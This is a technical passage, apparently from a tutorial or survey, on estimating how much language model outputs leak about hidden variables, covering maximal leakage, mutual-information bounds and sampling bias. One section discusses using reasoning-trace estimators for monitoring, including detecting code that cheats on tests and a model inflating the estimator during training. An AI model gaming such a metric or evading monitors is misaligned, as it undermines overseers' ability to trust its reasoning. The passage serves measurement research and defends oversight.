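where the sum runs over texts and the maximum over values of S. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), restate a result that they call the Miracle Theorem: g-leakage never exceeds the min-capacity, whatever the starting odds and whatever the gain function, provided that the gains lie between 0 and 1 and the set of guesses is finite.

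The proof starts from the expected gain with the text, Σ_t max_w Σ_s P(s) P(t | s) g(w, s). Replacing each P(t | s) with m(t), the highest probability that any value of S gives to that text, cannot lower the total, because no gain is negative. Since m(t) does not depend on s or the guess w, it factors out of the maximum and the inner sum, leaving Σ_t m(t) times the expected gain without the text. The text therefore multiplies the expected gain by at most Σ_t m(t).

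The upper limit of 1 on gains is only a convention, because rescaling them leaves the ratio unchanged, but the lower limit of 0 is essential. Suppose a reader in the running example wins a dollar for a right guess and loses a dollar for a wrong one. The expected winnings are zero without the text and 20 cents with it, so the ratio is infinite, while Σ m(t) is only 1.2. For bets like this, the difference in expected winnings is a more sensible measure than the ratio.

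Ratios can be misleading even when no gain is negative. Alvim and colleagues imagine a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords and a channel that prints one randomly chosen user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2^(−10,000) to 2^(−9,990). The chance of guessing some user's password, with the reader free to choose the user, rises from 0.1% to 100%. Both chances rise by a factor of 2^10, or 10 bits of leakage, but only the second increase matters, because the chance of guessing the whole database is still negligible.

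### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues start from the position of someone designing a system who doesn't know what the reader is after. Let U be anything the reader might want to guess that affects the text only through S. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the text can multiply the chance of guessing U, over all possible choices of U. They prove that it equals

L(S→T) = log₂ Σ max P(t | s)

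which is the formula for min-capacity again, except that the maximum runs only over values of S that can occur. For channel A, each of the 2^20 codes contributes 0.1 and the blank contributes 0.9, a total of about 104,858 and a leakage of 16.7 bits. Channel B has four possible outputs that each contribute 1, so its leakage is 2 bits.

Maximal leakage depends on which values of S are possible, but not on how likely each one is. When S = 1 in one conversation out of ten, the marker word's maximal leakage is still 0.263 bits, although its min-entropy leakage is zero. To see who could benefit, suppose ten operators use the model equally often, and S is 1 for one of them and 0 for the other nine. A reader who guesses which operator is behind a text without reading it is right 10% of the time. With the text, the best strategy is to name the S = 1 operator when the marker appears and any one of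 the others when it doesn't. This is right 12% of the time, or 1.2 times as often, which is the largest improvement that 0.263 bits of maximal leakage allows.

Issa and colleagues show that the limit stays the same if the reader chooses what to guess after seeing the text, needs only an approximate answer, makes several guesses, or has any nonnegative gain function. They also show that the text can add at most 1 − 2^(−L) to the chance of guessing any U correctly. For channel B that is 75 percentage points, which is exactly how much the reader who wants the first two digits gains.

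Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can exceed any fixed multiple of it. If the marker word's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the maximal leakage is 0.0286 bits and the mutual information is 0.00029 bits. The ratio grows from 9 to about 99 because maximal leakage falls in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, while mutual information falls in proportion to the square of that difference.

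Maximal leakage takes the worst case over aims but still averages over texts. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume that the designer will tolerate a text that reveals everything, as long as that text is rare enough. If channel A printed the code once in a million times, its maximal leakage would be only about 1 bit.

Someone who cannot tolerate a single such text needs a measure that applies to each text separately. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) defines one based on the expected number of guesses. It equals the largest value of log₂ [P(s)/P(s | t)] over s, and is infinite whenever the text t rules out a value of s that was possible before. It is therefore infinite both when channel A prints a code and for every output of channel B, so it cannot distinguish complete disclosure from the exclusion of some candidates.

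### The exact ceiling for a yes-or-no variable

When S has two equally likely values, there is an exact formula for the ideal reader's accuracy. For each text the reader chooses the value that makes it more probable, so

accuracy = ½ Σ max[P(t | S=0), P(t | S=1)]

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Summed over all texts, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-distances to the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |P(t | S=0) − P(t | S=1)|. Hence

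accuracy = ½ + TV/2

In the running example, the two distributions differ by 0.2 on texts with the marker and by 0.2 on texts without it, so TV is 0.2. The accuracy is 60%, as before, and the maximal leakage is log₂(1 + TV), again 0.263 bits.

Total variation (TV) also determines the ideal reader's accuracy when the mutual information is 0.1 bits about a fair yes-or-no variable S. Mutual information alone only places that accuracy between 55% and 68.4%. If one text in ten reveals S and the rest are blank, TV is 0.1 and the accuracy is 55%. If every text gives an equally strong hint, TV is 0.368 and the accuracy is 68.4%. Rare disclosure now helps the reader less than uniform hints, the reverse of the 20-digit code, because a reader who already guesses right half the time gains little from occasionally being told the answer. With the code, a reader has one chance in a million of guessing right,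 so almost every success comes from a disclosure.

### Why mutual information remains in use

*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over whether leakage measures should use Shannon's entropy or min-entropy. The right measure depends largely on the threat. Min-entropy leakage suits cases where the attacker has one guess and the designer knows which secret is the target, while maximal leakage suits cases where the designer doesn't know what the attacker wants. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, points out that an average such as mutual information is appropriate when a channel is used many times, but not when an attacker sees only one output or a few.

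Mutual information has an exact chain rule, which makes it possible to divide the total among the parts of a text or conversation. In the running example, the first output carries 0.0290 bits and the second adds 0.0279. Maximal leakage has only a one-sided rule, by which the leakage of two outputs together is at most the leakage of one plus the conditional leakage of the other. One output leaks 0.263 bits, two together still leak 0.263, and three leak 0.374. The second output seems to contribute nothing and the third 0.111 bits, although all three are of the same kind. (For separate secrets in separate, independent conversations, both measures simply add up.)

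Mutual information also measures how much reading the output can reduce average log-loss, the usual penalty for a forecast stated as probabilities. A reader who gives the true value probability q has a loss of −log₂ q. The ideal reader's average loss is H(S) before reading and H(S|T) after, so reading reduces it by exactly I(S;T). Mutual information therefore reflects every improvement in the odds, even when the best guess stays the same. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) places mutual information in the same family as maximal leakage, which corresponds to scoring only whether the guess is right.

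### Estimating a maximum over all texts

Mestel shows that the formula for maximal leakage also holds for infinitely many outputs, as with texts of unlimited length. Estimating it is another matter. For someone who can compute text probabilities, 2^L is the average over sampled texts of

max P(t | s) / P(t)

and the maximum requires a check of every possible value of S. An average over S, such as P(t), can be estimated from a sample of values, but a sample may not include the value that gives the maximum.

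Rare texts also make maximal leakage hard to estimate from a sample. With the version of channel A that prints the code once in a million times, a sample of 10,000 outputs will contain only blanks 99% of the time. The estimate is then 0 bits, while the true maximal leakage is 1.03 bits. The same sample also gives an estimate of 0 bits for the mutual information, but the true value is 0.00002 bits, so the error is negligible.

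Rare values of S have the same effect. If one value occurs in one conversation out of a million and always produces one text, while all other values always produce another, the maximal leakage is 1 bit, although it would be zero without the rare value. Issa and colleagues show that, for this reason, no number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate of maximal leakage unless one knows a lower limit θ on the probability of every value that can occur. With N possible texts, the number of samples needed then grows as N/θ, up to logarithmic factors.

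An experimenter who assigns S knows θ, but N is still a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts, so counting how often each text occurs is a hopeless way to estimate maximal leakage and a difficult way to estimate mutual information.

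## Computing the ceiling from the model's own probabilities

Mutual information is easiest to compute when the experimenter sets S and can read the probability that the model gives to each token. There is then no need to count how often each text occurs, because the token probabilities multiply to the probability of any text under any value of S. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a context c and a hidden value s, using the odds chosen for the experiment.
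2. Have the model write a text t under s.
3. Compute the probability of that same text under every possible value of S.
4. Work out the updated odds P(s′ | t, c) with Bayes' rule.
5. Record how much the text revealed, and average over many texts.

The third step depends on what S is. If S is an instruction in the prompt, the experimenter runs the same reply through the model with each possible instruction in turn. If S is a difference in training, each version of the model has to score the reply. If S is the temperature, the experimenter only has to rescale the token probabilities. Scoring a reply is much faster than writing one because the tokens already exist, so the model can process them all in a single pass. Scoring 500 replies under each of the 20 encoded instructions in Cywiński and colleagues' test set would take 10,000 passes.

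The calculation has to use logarithms because a reply's probability can be too small for a computer's standard number format. For example, a reply of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of about one in four, has a probability of about 2^(−2000). The tokens' logarithms can be added instead, and Bayes' rule uses only the differences between the totals.

For a one-token answer, such as yes or no, one forward pass for each value of S gives the whole next-token distribution. The experimenter can then compute the sum in the definition of I(S;T) over the entire vocabulary, without sampling.

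### Two averages with the same mean

In the fifth step, the experimenter can choose to record the log-ratio suggested by the definition of mutual information, log₂ [P(t | s)/P(t)], for the value s that was actually drawn. In the running example, the log-ratio is 0.263 bits when the marker word points to the true value, which happens 60% of the time, and −0.322 bits when it points to the wrong one. The mean is correct at 0.029 bits, but the standard deviation is 0.29 bits, about ten times as large. The experimenter therefore needs about 10,000 texts for a standard error of 10% of the mean.

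The alternative is to record the drop in entropy, H(S) − H(S | T = t). In the running example, every text leaves the odds at 60:40 one way or the other, so every text gives exactly 0.029 bits, and one text is enough to get the answer without sampling error.

The log-ratio is noisy because it depends on which value of S happened to be drawn. The updated odds give the probability of each value, so one can instead average the log-ratio over all values, weighted by those probabilities. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the odds after reading and the odds before. This averaging is a form of Rao–Blackwellization, which leaves the mean unchanged and never increases the variance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same technique to the divergence between two language models and proves both properties for that case.

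With even odds, the divergence and the drop in entropy are the same for every text. With uneven odds they agree only on average, and the guarantee of lower variance covers only the divergence. The difference is large when S = 1 in one conversation out of ten and the true value is 0.0105 bits:

| Quantity recorded for each text | Standard deviation | Texts needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
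| Log-ratio | 0.174 bits | 27,500 |
| Drop in entropy | 0.113 bits | 11,600 |
| Divergence | 0.0023 bits | 5 |

Averaging over the updated odds does not help when each text reveals either everything or nothing. Channel A prints a 20-digit code one time in ten, so a printed code gives 20 bits and a blank gives zero, whichever quantity one records. The standard deviation is 6 bits, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean requires 900 texts.

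Estimating H(T) and H(T|S) from separate samples and subtracting is a much worse method. The log-probability of a whole reply can easily vary by 30 bits between replies, in which case estimating a difference of 0.029 bits to within 10% takes about 200 million texts in each sample. Scoring the same text under each value of S avoids this problem, because whatever makes the text unusual under one value mostly makes it unusual under the others too.

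### When the scores do not match the sampler

These averages are correct only if the scores come from the same distribution as the texts. Suppose that in the running example the model chooses between the marker word and one other token, and the experimenter samples at temperature 1 but scores at temperature 0.5. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so odds of 60:40 become about 69:31. The drop in entropy is then 0.110 bits for every text, almost four times the true value. Because it is the same for every text, the wrong estimate looks very precise.

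The log-ratio goes wrong in the opposite direction. With the same faulty scores it averages 0.0015 bits, because the exaggerated odds cost more in the 40% of cases where they point the wrong way than they gain in the other 60%. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, restate a general rule from Barber and Agakov that covers this case. If q(s | t) is any set of odds over S, right or wrong, then

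average of log₂ [q(s | t)/P(s)] ≤ I(S;T)

The average log-ratio is therefore a lower bound even when the scores are wrong, as long as the experimenter computes P(t) by averaging those same scores over S. The entropy average isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound in that case. Computing both is useful because a gap larger than the sampling error shows that something is wrong with the scores. Agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, since both averages would be zero if the scores didn't depend on the marker word at all.

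Several things can cause a mismatch:

- Truncation. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens at each step. Suppose a sampler drops every token with a probability below 10%, and a certain token has a probability of 12% under S = 1 and 8% under S = 0. The token then never appears under S = 0, so seeing it settles the matter. Scores without the truncation put the odds at only 60:40.
- Hidden changes behind an interface. A company that provides a model over the internet may add its own instructions to the prompt, filter replies or replace the model with a newer version between sampling and scoring. Some interfaces also return probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, which is not enough to score a reply under a value of S that makes it unlikely.
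- Different software. Anwar and colleagues generated text on one server and computed its probabilities on another that ran different code. Small numerical differences between two such programs can add up over a long text.
- Different ways to split a text into tokens. A model may write "gold" as one token or as "go" and "ld", and the reader cannot tell which. If the experimenter scores only the sequence that was sampled, the result is the information in the tokens. By the data processing inequality this is at least as large as the information in the text, so it still works as a ceiling.

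### Too many values to list

Scoring a text under every value of S is impossible if S is a free-form instruction or a paragraph of hidden reasoning. The probability P(t | s) under the true value is still available, but the marginal probability P(t) is not.

One can try replacing P(t) with something easier to compute, such as the probability r(t) that the model gives the text with no instruction at all. Poole and colleagues show that any such stand-in leads to an upper bound if P(t | s) is exact:

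average of log₂ [P(t | s)/r(t)] = I(S;T) + D(P(t)‖r(t)) ≥ I(S;T)

The bound can be very loose. If the model in the running example writes the marker word only 20% of the time without an instruction, the formula gives 0.35 bits instead of 0.029. By Fano's inequality, 0.35 bits would allow a reader to be right up to 83% of the time, but no reader can average above 60%.

It is usually better to estimate P(t) from a random sample of values. Draw K − 1 further values of S from the original odds and score the text under each of them. The estimate can then either include the true value or leave it out:

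include it: P(t) ≈ (1/K) × [P(t | s) + sum over the K − 1 others]

leave it out: P(t) ≈ (1/(K − 1)) × [sum over the K − 1 others]

Leaving it out gives an upper bound. The other values are independent of the text, so their average is another stand-in r(t), and the previous formula applies.

Including the true value among the K values used to estimate P(t) gives a lower bound on the information. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains why: the true value usually makes the text more probable than other values do, so counting it again makes the estimate of P(t) too high and the information too low. Poole and colleagues first proved the general form of this bound, which underlies InfoNCE, a method for training a scoring function. A short proof uses a game in which the true value is shuffled in among the other K − 1 and a reader of the text guesses its position on the list. The average log-ratio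 is the information that the text gives about the position. The text depends on the list and the position only through the true value, so it cannot carry more information about them than it carries about S.

The lower bound from the game also cannot exceed log₂ K bits, the entropy of a position among K equally likely ones. With 16 values, the estimate is at most 4 bits.

Together the two versions bracket the true value. How close they come depends on how much each text reveals. To see this, let S be an instruction with millions of possible wordings, half of which raise the probability of the marker word to 0.6 while the other half lower it to 0.4. The mutual information is again 0.029 bits. With K = 16, the bounds average:

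| | True value | True value of S included | True value of S left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word, many wordings | 0.0290 bits | 0.0272 bits | 0.0310 bits |
| Channel B (always prints two digits) | 2 bits | 1.85 bits | infinite |
| Channel A (prints the code one time in ten) | 2 bits | 0.40 bits | infinite |

Sixteen values are enough for the marker word, because no wording makes the text much likelier than any other. For channel A, the lower bound misses four fifths of the information. The cap of log₂ K, here 4 bits, applies to each text separately, so a printed code counts for only 4 bits although it reveals 20, and a blank counts for zero. The average can therefore be well below log₂ K even when K is too small. With 65,536 values, the lower bound for channel A would reach 1.59 bits.

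The upper bound is infinite for both channels because sometimes none of the other 15 codes could have produced the text, and the estimate of P(t) is then zero. A language model that samples without truncation rarely gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but the bound can still be very large. If a text is 2^300 times as likely under the true value as under any other value in the sample, it counts for 300 bits. When that happens often, H(S) is the better upper bound.

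The lower bound remains valid even if the scores are wrong, because the reader in the guessing game can use any odds without doing better than the ideal reader. The upper bound, however, requires the true P(t | s). An experimenter who scores at the wrong temperature can therefore get two numbers that seem to bracket the true value but are both below it.

Both bounds are common in the design of scientific experiments, where S is an unknown quantity such as the location of a source and T is the data. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses the lower bound to choose experiments and the upper bound to check that the lower one is tight. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (2026) reports both, mostly with a million comparison values for each of 2,048 simulated runs, which raises the cap to about 20 bits. The same settings would require about two billion scorings, which take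 little compute with a simple simulator but a great deal with a large language model.

Accurate estimates generally take a lot of computation. According to *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018), when the standard estimate uses fresh comparison values for each text, its bias is inversely proportional to the number of those values and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of texts. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many comparison values per text and a hundred times as many texts, or a thousand times as many scorings.

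A better choice of comparison values can save most of that work. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019) notes that drawing them from the original odds works well when reading the text changes those odds little. Otherwise, the paper draws them from q(s′ | t), a guess at the updated odds, and corrects for the difference by averaging P(s′)P(t | s′)/q(s′ | t). For channel A, a simple program could propose the printed code when there is one and a random code when the text is blank, so that one proposal gives P(t) exactly. The guess is harder to make for a real model. If it leaves out values that could have produced the text, the estimate of P(t) is too low and the upper bound may be needlessly loose.

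### The group of 16

Anwar and colleagues use the version that includes the true value to measure how closely a model's written reasoning is tied to its final output. For each prompt x the model writes 16 reasoning traces, z₁ to z₁₆, each followed by an output, o₁ to o₁₆. The estimate for one output is

Îᵢ = log P(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [ (1/16) Σ P(oᵢ | zₖ, x) ]

where the sum runs over all 16 traces. The trace takes the role of S here and the output the role of T. A monitor reads the trace to predict something about the output, which is the other way round, but mutual information is the same in both directions.

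The estimate is high when an output is much more probable after its own trace than after the other 15. It is zero when each output is equally probable after every trace. The method suits training because the training algorithm, GRPO, already generates a group of replies to each prompt, so the only extra work is 256 scorings per prompt. It also needs no trained scoring function, since the model's own log-probabilities are the best possible scores.

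Because the sum includes the output's own trace, the average is a lower bound on I(O;Z|X) and cannot exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 2.77 nats. Anwar and colleagues describe the estimator as having high bias and low variance, and warn that a model trained to maximise it might raise the estimate without raising the true mutual information. For example, a model that switched from channel A to channel B would raise its estimate from 0.40 to 1.85 bits while the mutual information stayed at 2 bits.

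In training, Anwar and colleagues divide each Îᵢ by the length of the output so that the model gains nothing by writing more. Neither Fano's inequality nor the square-root bound applies to the resulting information per token. Multiplying the average per-token value by the average length does not recover the average information per output. Suppose one output has 10 tokens and an estimate of 4 bits, and another has 100 tokens and an estimate of 1 bit. The average is 2.5 bits per output. The per-token values average 0.205 bits, and multiplying that by the average length of 55 tokens gives 11.3 bits, which exceeds the cap.

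A further difficulty is that a monitor normally wants to know one property Y of the output, such as whether the code cheats on a test. Anwar and colleagues prove that

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

Only the first term on the right matters to the monitor. The second covers everything else the trace reveals about the output, such as variable names. The estimator gives a lower bound on the sum, so it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the first term. For example, a trace could reveal 3 bits about variable names and nothing about cheating.

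### Scores from a different model

Sometimes the probabilities of the source that produced a text are unknown, as with human writing. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the first half of a passage of English prose reveals about the second, and how that amount grows with the length of the passage. In place of the true probabilities, it uses those that Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B assigns to Wikipedia articles and books published before 1919.

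Write S for the first half, T for the second, P for the true distribution and Q for the scoring model. The average of −log₂ Q(t) over real texts is called the cross-entropy, and it is never below the true entropy H(T). The excess is D(P‖Q), the divergence of the model from the truth. The same holds for −log₂ Q(t | s) and H(T|S). Chen and colleagues subtract one cross-entropy from the other, which gives

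estimate = I(S;T) + (excess for T alone) − (excess for T given S)

Each cross-entropy is too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels the errors only if they are equal. Suppose the true value is 0.029 bits. If the first cross-entropy is too high by 0.05 bits and the second by 0.02, the estimate is 0.059 bits. If the errors are swapped, the estimate is −0.001 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It approaches the true value only as the scoring model approaches the true distribution.

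One source of error is the start of the text. Models of this kind condition on a special token that marks the beginning of a document, but the second half of a passage often starts in the middle of a sentence. The model gives such openings too little probability, which raises the first cross-entropy and so the estimate. Most of the error comes from the first two tokens, so Chen and colleagues compute an entropy for those from how often each pair of tokens occurs in the data. They average this figure with the model's own, giving the pair-count figure a weight of four fifths. The correction matters for short passages but makes almost no difference for long ones. The problem affects excerpts from the middle of a chatbot's reply but not complete replies.

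For long passages, Chen and colleagues expect the estimate to be too low instead. Predicting the second half from the first requires the model to capture every connection between the two, which is harder than modelling the second half alone, so the second excess is probably larger. DeepSeek V3 Base and LLaMA 3.1 70B gave lower estimates than the 405B model for long passages from the same books, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these two models approximate English less well at that length. This is plausible, but it assumes that the second excess dominates. A smaller first excess would also lower the estimate.

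As a check, Chen and colleagues used a second estimator, vCLUB, which doesn't use Q(t). It compares the average of log Q(t | s) for real pairs with its average for shuffled pairs, where the second half comes from a different passage. With exact probabilities this gives an upper bound, but not always a close one. In the running example it is 0.058 bits, twice the true value. With a poor scoring model, the result may not be an upper bound. The two estimators gave similar results, which supports the correction for the first two tokens. Their agreement is weaker evidence about long passages, because both use the same Q(t | s) and Chen and colleagues expect both to be too low there.

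An experimenter who sets S can avoid this uncertainty even when the model's probabilities are unavailable. Suppose a company's chatbot receives one of 20 instructions, and an open model scores its replies. The experimenter can compute the open model's probability for each reply under all 20 instructions and average those probabilities to get Q(t). The log-ratios then come from a proper probability distribution over S, so by Barber and Agakov's rule, their average is a lower bound on the mutual information, however poorly the open model imitates the chatbot. Subtracting the open model's cross-entropy with the instruction from its cross-entropy without one does not give a bound in either direction.

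## Estimating from counted samples

Often an experimenter has no token probabilities at all, only N texts, each labelled with the value of S under which the model wrote it. The simplest method is then to count. If n(s,t) of the samples pair the value s with the text t, the frequency n(s,t)/N stands in for the probability P(s,t), and the same goes for s and t separately. Putting these frequencies into the formula for mutual information gives the plug-in estimate:

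Î = Σ [n(s,t)/N] log₂ [ N n(s,t) / (n(s) n(t)) ]

Estimating from counted samples works well for the marker word, where there are only four combinations to count. With 1,000 texts, the estimate averages 0.030 bits, and the true value is 0.029 bits.

The plug-in estimate fails on raw text. Take 1,000 replies, 500 written under each value of S, and suppose that no two are the same. Each text then appears with only one label, so in the sample the text determines S. The estimate of H(S|T) is therefore zero, and the plug-in estimate of the mutual information is 1 bit, the full entropy of S. It would still be 1 bit if the experimenter had assigned the labels at random after the model had finished writing. *Estimating the Mutual Information between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) points out that a value that occurs only once is no evidence of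 dependence or of independence, so only repeated values provide evidence.

### How large the bias is

The same error occurs in milder form whenever there are many kinds of text for the number of samples. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, derives its size. Let p be the true probabilities of m categories and p̂ the observed frequencies. The entropy calculated from the frequencies is, in nats,

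H(p̂) = H(p) + Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) ln pᵢ − D(p̂‖p)

The middle term averages zero because each p̂ᵢ equals pᵢ on average. The divergence D is never negative, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. For large samples, D is close to ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. The variance of p̂ᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so each term of the sum averages (1 − pᵢ)/N, and the sum averages (m − 1)/N. The bias is therefore about −(m − 1)/2N nats.

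Mutual information equals H(S) + H(T) − H(S,T). Write |S| and |T| for the number of values of each variable. If every combination can occur, the joint entropy has |S||T| categories. It is the most underestimated of the three, and it is the one with the minus sign. Adding up the three errors gives the bias of the plug-in mutual information:

(|S| − 1)(|T| − 1) / 2N nats

With two values of S, 500 categories of text and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.36 bits, even when S and the text are independent. With 100,000 samples it gives 0.0036 bits. The formula is only the leading term of a series, so it is inaccurate when samples are scarce. The table shows average estimates for 500 equally likely categories and an independent, fair yes-or-no S, so the true value is always zero. The last column applies a correction explained below.

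| Samples | Leading-term formula | Plug-in estimate | After Miller–Madow correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.51 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.36 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.18 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.036 bits | 0.037 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.0036 bits | 0.0036 bits | 0.0000 bits |

By Fano's inequality, 0.42 bits would allow a reader to be right up to 86% of the time, when in fact no reader can do better than 50%. Ordinary error bars don't reveal this bias. At 1,000 samples the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.02 bits, so repeated experiments would agree closely on a value about twenty standard deviations from the truth. By Paninski's rule of thumb for entropy, bias outweighs random error until the number of samples reaches roughly m²/(ln m)², where m is the number of possible combinations. For 1,000 combinations,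 that is about 21,000 samples.

A better warning sign is that the estimate falls as the sample grows. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* applies this test to two data sets, of 250,000 and 50,000 pairs, in which one variable is binary and the other has several thousand values. With several earlier estimators, the estimated mutual information rises as the subsamples get smaller, although the dependence stays the same.

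The plug-in estimate can also be too low. If some combinations of S and T are impossible, the joint entropy has fewer categories, and the general formula for the bias is (m_ST − |S| − |T| + 1)/2N, where m_ST counts the possible combinations. (Paninski's paper prints −1 in place of the final +1.) When each of the 500 categories occurs under only one value of S, m_ST is 500 and the bias is −1/2N. Paninski notes that the bias can also be negative when every combination is possible but most of the probability falls on a few of them.

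### Corrections and their limits

The Miller–Madow correction adds the missing (m − 1)/2N to each entropy, using the number of categories that appeared in the sample as m. In the table's example with 1,000 samples, about 432 of the 500 categories and 632 of the 1,000 combinations appear, so the correction removes 0.14 bits of the false signal and leaves 0.27. It works once there are about ten samples per combination, because by then nearly every combination has appeared.

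The correction does not help on raw text. If 1,000 replies are all different, there are 1,000 observed texts and 1,000 observed combinations of S and text, so the text entropy and the joint entropy receive the same correction and the two cancel. Only the correction to H(S) remains, and it raises the estimate by 0.0007 bits.

Another standard correction, the jackknife, recomputes the entropy with each sample left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. Paninski shows that when almost all samples are different, Miller–Madow raises an entropy estimate by only half a nat and the jackknife by one nat, however large the underestimate is. He also proves that if the categories become finer as data is added, so that the number of samples per category stays bounded, the bias of all three estimators remains while their variance goes to zero.

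Like these methods, Paninski's own estimators add up a fixed weight a_j for each category that occurs j times. In the plug-in estimate, a_j is −(j/N) ln(j/N). The expected contribution of a category with probability p is a polynomial in p, and the bias is the sum of the gaps between that polynomial and −p ln p over all categories. Choosing weights that keep the polynomial close to −p ln p for every p therefore reduces the bias. Paninski chooses them to minimise an upper bound on the error that holds for any distribution with m categories. This requires a value for m, and for whole replies m is so large that the bound is useless.

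In *Beyond Maximum Likelihood*, Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) give the best worst-case performance that any method can achieve. To estimate the entropy of a variable with m values, the best method needs a number of samples proportional to m/ln m, a result they credit to Valiant and Valiant, while the plug-in estimate needs a number proportional to m. For the mutual information between two variables with k values each, the corresponding figures are k²/ln k and k². Their estimator uses the plug-in formula with a bias correction for common values, and for rare ones it replaces −p ln p with a polynomial whose powers of p can be estimated without bias. With n samples, it performs about as well as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n samples.

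Reducing the number of samples needed by a logarithmic factor can make a practical difference. Jiao and colleagues simulated seven variables with 200 values each and used pairwise mutual information to work out which of them were directly linked. With their estimator, the algorithm found every link with slightly more than 5,000 samples. With the plug-in estimate, it needed more than 25,000. The reduction makes little difference for raw text, because dividing the 10^47 possible ten-token texts by the logarithm of their number still leaves about 10^45. These figures are for the least favourable distribution, and a model that nearly always writes one of a few dozen replies is far easier to measure.

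Finding out whether there is any dependence at all takes fewer samples. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) study how many samples are needed to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε. For a yes-or-no S and m categories of text, the number grows as the smaller of m^(3/4)/ε and m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ten times as many categories therefore require about five times as many samples.

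### Learning from repeats

Hernández and Samengo designed an estimator for cases where S has few values and T has very many. For a fair yes-or-no S, the evidence comes mainly from texts that appear exactly twice. Half of these pairs will have different values of S if the text is independent of S, and none will if the text determines S.

To convert this share into an amount of information, Hernández and Samengo assume that the probability of S given the text varies across texts according to a Beta distribution, whose spread is the only adjustable parameter here. They choose the spread that makes the observed labels most probable. If a third of the pairs have mixed labels and hardly any text appears more than twice, the estimate is about 0.28 bits.

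The assumption matters because the pairs alone do not determine the mutual information. If all texts are equally likely, a one-third share of mixed pairs could mean 0.26 bits, if every text gives an equally strong hint about S, or 0.33 bits, if a third of the texts reveal S and the rest reveal nothing. Hernández and Samengo tested a case that the Beta distribution fits badly and found some bias, though less than with the other methods they tried. In another test, the bias was small even though about 80% of the samples had values that occurred only once. Since the estimate cannot be negative, it is too high on average when the true value is zero.

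The method cannot give a useful estimate unless some texts repeat among the samples. If a model chooses evenly among 2^30 texts, about a billion, the first repeat comes after about 41,000 samples on average. Replies of several hundred tokens, sampled at an ordinary temperature, may never repeat.

### Shuffled labels

A common check on any of these estimates is to shuffle the labels randomly among the texts and recalculate. Shuffling destroys any connection between S and T, so any information still measured is bias. In the example with 500 categories and 1,000 samples, the shuffled data would give about 0.42 bits, the same as the real data, so the experimenter would know to disregard the result.

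Shuffling also provides a significance test. If S and T are independent, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so with 999 shuffles the chance that the real labels give the single highest estimate is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any estimator and any sample size.

Subtracting the shuffled average from the real estimate is less reliable, because the bias differs when S and T are connected. Suppose each of the 500 categories occurs under only one value of S. The true information is 1 bit, and the plug-in estimate from 1,000 samples is almost exactly right. The shuffled labels still give 0.42 bits, so subtraction lowers the estimate from about 1 bit to 0.58 bits.

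With raw text, the subtraction always gives zero. If all 1,000 replies are different, the estimate is 1 bit with the real labels and 1 bit with every shuffle. The difference is therefore zero whether the model's text has nothing to do with S or states S in every reply. Shuffling the labels can show that the estimator has failed, but it can't recover the true mutual information.

The result also depends on how the experimenter shuffles the labels. If S = 1 occurs mostly with programming questions and S = 0 mostly with cooking questions, the replies will differ because the questions do. Shuffling labels across all questions also breaks the link between label and question, so the gap between the real and shuffled estimates includes the effect of that link. For the conditional mutual information I(S;T|C), the experimenter should shuffle labels only among replies to the same prompt, which requires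 several replies per prompt. If ten replies from one conversation share a label and much of their wording, they should still share a label after the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled estimates will be too low, and ordinary repetition will look like information about S.

### Sorting texts into categories

The usual remedy is to replace each text with a category g(T) before counting, such as whether it contains a certain word, its length range, its topic, or a cluster of replies that mean the same thing. This leaves few enough combinations of S and g(T) for the samples to fill, so the bias becomes manageable. With two values of S and 500 categories, 360,000 samples reduce the bias to a thousandth of a bit. With the 20 encoded instructions in Cywiński and colleagues' test set and the same 500 categories, reducing it to a hundredth of a bit would take about 680,000 replies.

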